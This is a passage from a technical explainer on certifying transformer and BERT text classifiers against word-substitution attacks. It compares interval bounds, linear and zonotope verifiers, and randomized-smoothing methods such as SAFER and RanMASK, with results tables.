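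Softmax loosens the bounds further. Suppose a text has two words and both attention scores range from −1 to 1. Their exponentials range from 0.37 to 2.72, and the sum of the two from 0.74 to 5.44. Dividing one range by the other gives a weight between 0.07 and 3.69, although no weight can exceed 1. Rewriting the formula as 1 / (1 + exp(other score − own score)) gives the exact range, 0.12 to 0.88. But the next step still treats the two weights as independent, so the bounds allow both to be 0.88 at once. If the scores range from −8 to 8 instead, each weight can be almost anything between 0 and 1, and the bounds hardly restrict which word the network attends to.

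Layer normalisation adds another division, since it subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate and divides the result by their standard deviation. When the ranges are wide, the lower limit for the standard deviation can be close to zero, which makes the upper limit on the output very large.

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measured how much this division by the standard deviation matters. It computed how far a word's vector can move while the prediction is still guaranteed by the paper's bounds, and compared this with the distance to the nearest vocabulary word that changes the prediction. For a one-layer transformer on SST, the certified distance averaged 0.08% of the distance to that word with the division and 69% without it. Clean accuracy was about the same (83.0% with the division and 83.2% without).

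These networks were trained from scratch without the division, but BERT was trained with it, so removing it from BERT would change the input to every later layer and probably require substantial retraining.

### Depth and context

In a CNN, swapping one word affects only the few windows that contain it. After a transformer's first attention layer, every word's vector can depend on every other word. One swap therefore widens the ranges at all positions, and the next layer multiplies these wider ranges by each other.

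Shi and colleagues trained transformers with one to three layers and no division in the normalisation. The table gives the average distance that one word's vector can move on SST, using ordinary Euclidean distance:

| Layers | Certified by IBP | Certified by linear bounds | Nearest word that changes the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00027 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| 2 | 0.00000038 | 0.315 | 0.628 |
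| 3 | 0.00000000067 | 0.173 | 0.590 |

Each extra layer reduces the distance that IBP can certify by a factor of about 600. If this continued to 12 layers, the certified distance would be around 10^-34. The bounds are becoming looser, but the networks are not becoming much more fragile, because the distance to the nearest harmful word hardly changes.

Pretrained language models are normally trained networks, and certified training can make a network much easier to bound. Xu and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with IBP and certified over 76% of SST-2 sentences. But a pretrained model's accuracy depends on weights that were not trained to give tight intervals. Certified training would have to change those weights considerably, and might destroy much of what the model had learned from unlabelled text. No published experiment seems to have measured how much the model would retain.

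BERT's use of context also rules out drawing the box after a learned layer, as Jia and colleagues did, because that layer must handle each word separately. After BERT's first attention layer, a word's vector depends on the whole text, so the same approach would require a separate calculation for every combination of swaps.

BERT also splits uncommon words into pieces. If a word is one piece and its synonym is three, the swap shifts everything after it, and no natural box contains texts of different lengths. Huang and colleagues used IBP on a network that reads letters, where the attacker replaced letters one for one and so kept the length the same. Ye and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they describe IBP as inapplicable to networks that read letters or pieces of words.

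### What deterministic verifiers have certified

A verifier can avoid some of this growth by keeping linear functions of the input instead of plain intervals. For attention, it needs linear bounds on a product xy. Let x run from l_x to u_x and y from l_y to u_y. Neither x − l_x nor y − l_y can be negative, so their product can't be either. Multiplying out gives

xy ≥ l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y

and the same argument with x − l_x and u_y − y gives

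xy ≤ u_y x + l_x y − l_x u_y

Shi and colleagues proved that no other pair of planes leaves a smaller average gap over the rectangle of possible values. They similarly bound the exponential and the division with straight lines, and carry the bounds forwards from the input inside attention and backwards from the output elsewhere. On networks a quarter of the usual width, this combined method took about 25 seconds and gave bounds almost as tight as those of an entirely backward method, which took 140 to 180 seconds.

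Their networks had at most three layers, with vectors of 256 numbers in the attention layers and 512 in the others. They tested ten correctly classified sentences per setting, and the attacker could perturb one word, or two in sentences of up to 16 words. They left BERT out because they considered it too hard to bound tightly with the methods of the time.

*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced a verifier called DeepT. It describes the possible values with a *zonotope*, which writes each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. If two values are both 3 + e, where e is one of these unknowns, their difference is exactly 0, whereas subtracting their intervals would give a range from −2 to 2. DeepT certified distances on average 28 times larger than those of the best earlier method.

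DeepT also produced the first certificates for transformers on long texts where the attacker may replace every word with any of its synonyms. It certified a high proportion of these texts, and trying every variant would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long. The certified IMDB experiments use the same kind of attack, but DeepT's certificates don't cover models the size of BERT.

Researchers are still improving the bounds for attention. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) use the fact that a product xy has two equally good planes that bound it from below. If x and y are the same number between −1 and 1, the planes become −2x − 1 and 2x − 1. Each falls to −3 at one end, although the product x² never falls below 0. Averaging the two planes gives −1 everywhere, which raises the lowest value from −3 to −1. Their method,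 BuFFeT, searches for the best mixture at every multiplication, using gradient steps like those in training.

BuFFeT was tested on transformers with up to six layers and on TinyBERT, a four-layer compressed version of BERT. Its certified distance was up to 3.6 times that of Shi and colleagues on the six-layer transformers and up to about 2.7 times on TinyBERT. It was not compared with DeepT, so it is unclear whether BuFFeT improves on the 2021 results.

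For the six-layer network on SST, the search took 974 seconds on average to find the certified distance, while the older method took 11 seconds. At 974 seconds per word, testing one word in each of 1,000 sentences would take 11 days. A simpler version that chooses one of the two planes by a fixed rule took 13 seconds, but its gains were smaller, at most 1.8 times.

BuFFeT's certificates also cover changes to only one word's vector. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the region around that vector may contain few real words, so a larger certified distance may not protect against any more synonyms.

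TinyBERT is pretrained, but in these experiments it was less accurate on SST than the transformers trained from scratch (80.9% against 82.3% to 83.2%). The verified version uses ReLU instead of BERT's smoother activation function, which may have lowered its accuracy. Verifying TinyBERT therefore doesn't recover the 9 points of accuracy that a small CNN loses to BERT on SST-2.

Other recent work has also used small networks. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) covers insertions and deletions as well as substitutions, but for a one-layer transformer. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) reports that tighter softmax bounds certified many more images of handwritten digits.

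*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that passing bounds through a four-layer transformer one layer at a time failed in every test that involved more than one layer. The paper also describes an alternative that replaces all earlier layers with a single linear approximation and estimates its error from 30 sampled points. This worked much better, but the result is not a proof because sampling can miss the largest error.

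Abad Rocamora and colleagues limited how quickly the output of small character-level networks can change, but attention makes this difficult too. If a query and a key both equal x, their product is x², whose derivative, 2x, grows without limit as x grows. A pretrained model has no built-in limit of this kind, and adding one would again mean changing its weights. This approach does not seem to have produced a certified result for any pretrained text model.

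### Certifying a vote instead of a network

Randomized smoothing makes many random changes to a text, runs the network on each version and returns the most common answer. Swapping a few words in the text changes the random versions only slightly, so it can change the share of versions that give each answer only slightly. This argument doesn't depend on what happens inside the network, so it works for any network, including BERT.

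SAFER, the method of Ye and colleagues, replaces each word at random with a word from its *perturbation set*, a larger group of related words that includes the word itself. Suppose a word and its synonym have perturbation sets of equal size that share 90% of their members. One can then pair the random draws for the two words so that they agree 90% of the time. For a whole text, all the draws agree with a probability of at least

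q₁ × q₂ × … × q_n

where q_i is the smallest overlap between the perturbation set of word i and that of any of its synonyms. Let D be 1 minus this product. No choice of swaps can change any label's share of the vote by more than D. With two labels, the prediction is certain to survive if the correct label's share exceeds ½ + D.

For a text with two replaceable words and overlaps of 0.9, D is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so the correct label needs more than 69% of the vote. With six such words it needs about 97%. With seven, D exceeds ½ and even a unanimous vote is not enough.

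A typical IMDB review has dozens of replaceable words. With 33 of them, the overlaps would have to average about 98%. SAFER can achieve this because it builds a word's perturbation set by following chains of synonyms and taking the 100 closest words it reaches, or all of them if there are fewer than 100. When a group of words linked by these chains has fewer than 100 members, they all have the same perturbation set, so their overlap is 100% and swapping one for another doesn't affect the vote.

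This resembles giving all linked synonyms the same vector, with a limit on how far the merging can go. Raising the limit K makes the vote more stable but blurs the text. Ye and colleagues measured this for a CNN on IMDB:

| K | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5 | 65.6 |
| 50 | 88.5 | 77.3 |
| 100 | 88.1 | 81.2 |
| 250 | 84.8 | 80.0 |
| 1,000 | 67.5 | 65.1 |

At K = 100, clean accuracy is one or two points below the usual 89% to 90% for a normally trained CNN, a much smaller drop than the 8 points for certified training in 2019. Certified accuracy is also slightly higher than the 79.7% that certified training reached with the same synonym lists.

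With smoothed BERT, certified accuracy rises to 87.35%. In the same experiments, plain BERT had 91% clean accuracy but only 20.1% under TextFooler, an attack that replaces important words with counter-fitted neighbours. The smoothed version's certified accuracy is therefore less than 4 points below plain BERT's clean accuracy. The corresponding gap for the CNN of Jia and colleagues was about 15 points.

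### Why the advantage depends on the synonym lists

The 87.35% doesn't hold under the 2019 substitution sets. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, SAFER and CISS with BERT certify 69.20% and 75.25% of IMDB reviews, while a small CNN with EIBC certifies 84.78%, even though BERT has higher clean accuracy.

SAFER's own lists include every word with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, with no limit of eight neighbours. That alone would make the lists longer. But Ye and colleagues also remove directions that most words share from the counter-fitted vectors. This tends to lower the similarity between words, so the lists may well be shorter overall.

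How synonyms link together probably matters even more. In the 2019 lists, 19,122 words belong to a single linked group. SAFER can't use the whole group as a perturbation set, so it takes the 100 closest words, which differ from one synonym to the next. The overlaps between these sets then fall below 1 and multiply across the review. If the lists in the SAFER experiments break up into smaller groups, many more swaps have no effect on the vote.

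The results are consistent with this. Certified training scores about 12 points lower under the 2019 lists than under SAFER's, while SAFER with BERT scores 18 points lower. The 2019 lists seem harder for both methods, especially SAFER, though different training settings could also explain some of the drop.

More computing power wouldn't close the gap. Ye and colleagues prove that their bound is the best possible for a method that uses only the vote on the original text, because the worst case it allows for occurs in some network. A tighter bound from the same vote would require information about the network itself.

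CISS adds random noise to an internal representation of the text instead of swapping words, and uses interval bounds to put an upper limit on how far synonym swaps can move that representation. Its certified accuracy is 6 points higher than SAFER's, but the interval bounds bring back some of the looseness that smoothing was meant to avoid.

SAFER's results also vary greatly between datasets. On Amazon reviews, it certified only 24.9% of the texts with a CNN, though certified training did worse, at 14.0%.

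### What a probabilistic certificate costs

Computing the exact vote over all random versions of a review is infeasible, so SAFER estimates the vote from a sample. Its certificate therefore holds only with a chosen level of confidence, whereas an IBP certificate has no sampling error. At a 1% error level, a text whose true vote is too close for a certificate has at most a 1% chance of receiving one anyway.

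The sample also has to be large. By a standard statistical inequality, 1,000 random versions are enough to estimate the correct label's share to within about 0.05 at this error level, and halving that margin takes four times as many. Certifying 1,000 reviews with 1,000 versions each would mean running BERT a million times, whereas IBP needs about as much computation per review as two runs of a small network.

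The certificate applies to the vote and not to BERT itself, so a user has to classify every new review by vote to benefit from it. When the vote is clear, a smaller sample would be enough to find the most common answer, but each prediction would still take many times as much computation as a single run of BERT.

### Hiding words instead of swapping them

SAFER needs to know the attacker's synonym lists. RanMASK, a smoothing method from 2021, does not. It hides a random selection of words behind a blank marker and takes a vote over many such selections. If none of the words that the attacker changed are visible, the network receives exactly the same input as before. For a text of n words with s left visible, changing d words can therefore alter any label's share of the vote by at most

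Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words out of n.

For a review of 200 words with 20 left visible, changing one word gives Δ = 0.1. Changing six gives 0.47, so the correct label needs 97% of the vote. Changing seven gives 0.53, and no certificate is possible. The guarantee therefore covers at most six changed words, though each can be replaced with any word, while the certificates of Jia and colleagues allow every word in the review to change to a listed synonym. Hiding more words would allow more changes, but the network already has to classify the review from a tenth of its text.

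*CluCERT*, from December 2025, adapts this idea to large language models. It first has a language model rank the words by importance and keeps a fixed number of them. It then hides some of those words and fills the gaps with synonyms, so that the classifier receives ordinary text instead of blanks. It groups the resulting versions by meaning and counts only the votes from the largest group. The bound becomes γΔ, where γ, between 0 and 1, measures how reliably the filled-in text preserves the original meaning.

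Both changes can increase the number of swaps *CluCERT* certifies, but they raise questions about the guarantee. The certificate applies to the shortened text, and a swap in the full text could change which words the language model keeps. An attack might also change which group is largest. The inequality limits how much the vote over all versions can change, but not necessarily how much the vote over a group that depends on the text can change. The theorem in *CluCERT* on the benefit of grouping assumes that grouping shifts votes towards the correct label.

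Running a large language model on many versions of each text takes a lot of computation. *CluCERT* reduces the computation by shortening the text and choosing synonyms from WordNet and word vectors, whereas an earlier method used a language model to fill in the blanks.

### BERT under attack

*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* lists the accuracy of BERT on IMDB with eleven earlier defences. None of these figures is a certified accuracy. The main results under TextFooler are:

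| Defence | Type | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.1 | 10.3 |
| ASCC | Adversarial training | 87.8 | 19.4 |
| DNE | Adversarial training and averaging | 90.4 | 28.0 |
| FreeLB++ | Adversarial training | 93.2 | 45.3 |
| SAFER | Smoothing | 93.5 | 9.5 |
| RanMASK | Smoothing | 93.2 | 22.0 |
| Text-CRS | Smoothing | 91.5 | 84.4 |
| GBM | Limits on derivatives | 92.1 | 90.6 |

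FreeLB++ trains BERT on adversarial shifts of its word vectors, which raises clean accuracy by about a point. But the attack still halves the model's accuracy. ASCC loses 4.3 points of clean accuracy and gains only 9 points under attack, although it worked much better on small networks against attacks with shorter synonym lists.

SAFER does slightly worse under attack than BERT with no defence, even though its certified accuracy is 69% or 87%, depending on the synonym lists. Both results can hold because TextFooler can use words outside the lists that SAFER's certificates cover. SAFER's clean accuracy of 93.5%, higher than plain BERT's, also suggests that the version tested here used weaker smoothing than the certified one.

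Text-CRS, a 2024 smoothing method that also covers inserting, deleting and reordering words, keeps 84.4% accuracy. It is the only one of the earlier defences above 50%. Its certificates are probabilistic too, and the table doesn't show how many of these reviews they cover.

GBM's 90.6% accuracy under attack would mean that the attack succeeds on very few reviews. But the paper derives its limits on derivatives only for LSTMs, CNNs and S4, and it describes BERT as supplying word vectors to an LSTM or CNN. The limits therefore appear to cover the layers on top of BERT but not its attention layers, where a swap first spreads to the rest of the text. The accuracy may be real, but it can't certify the whole model.
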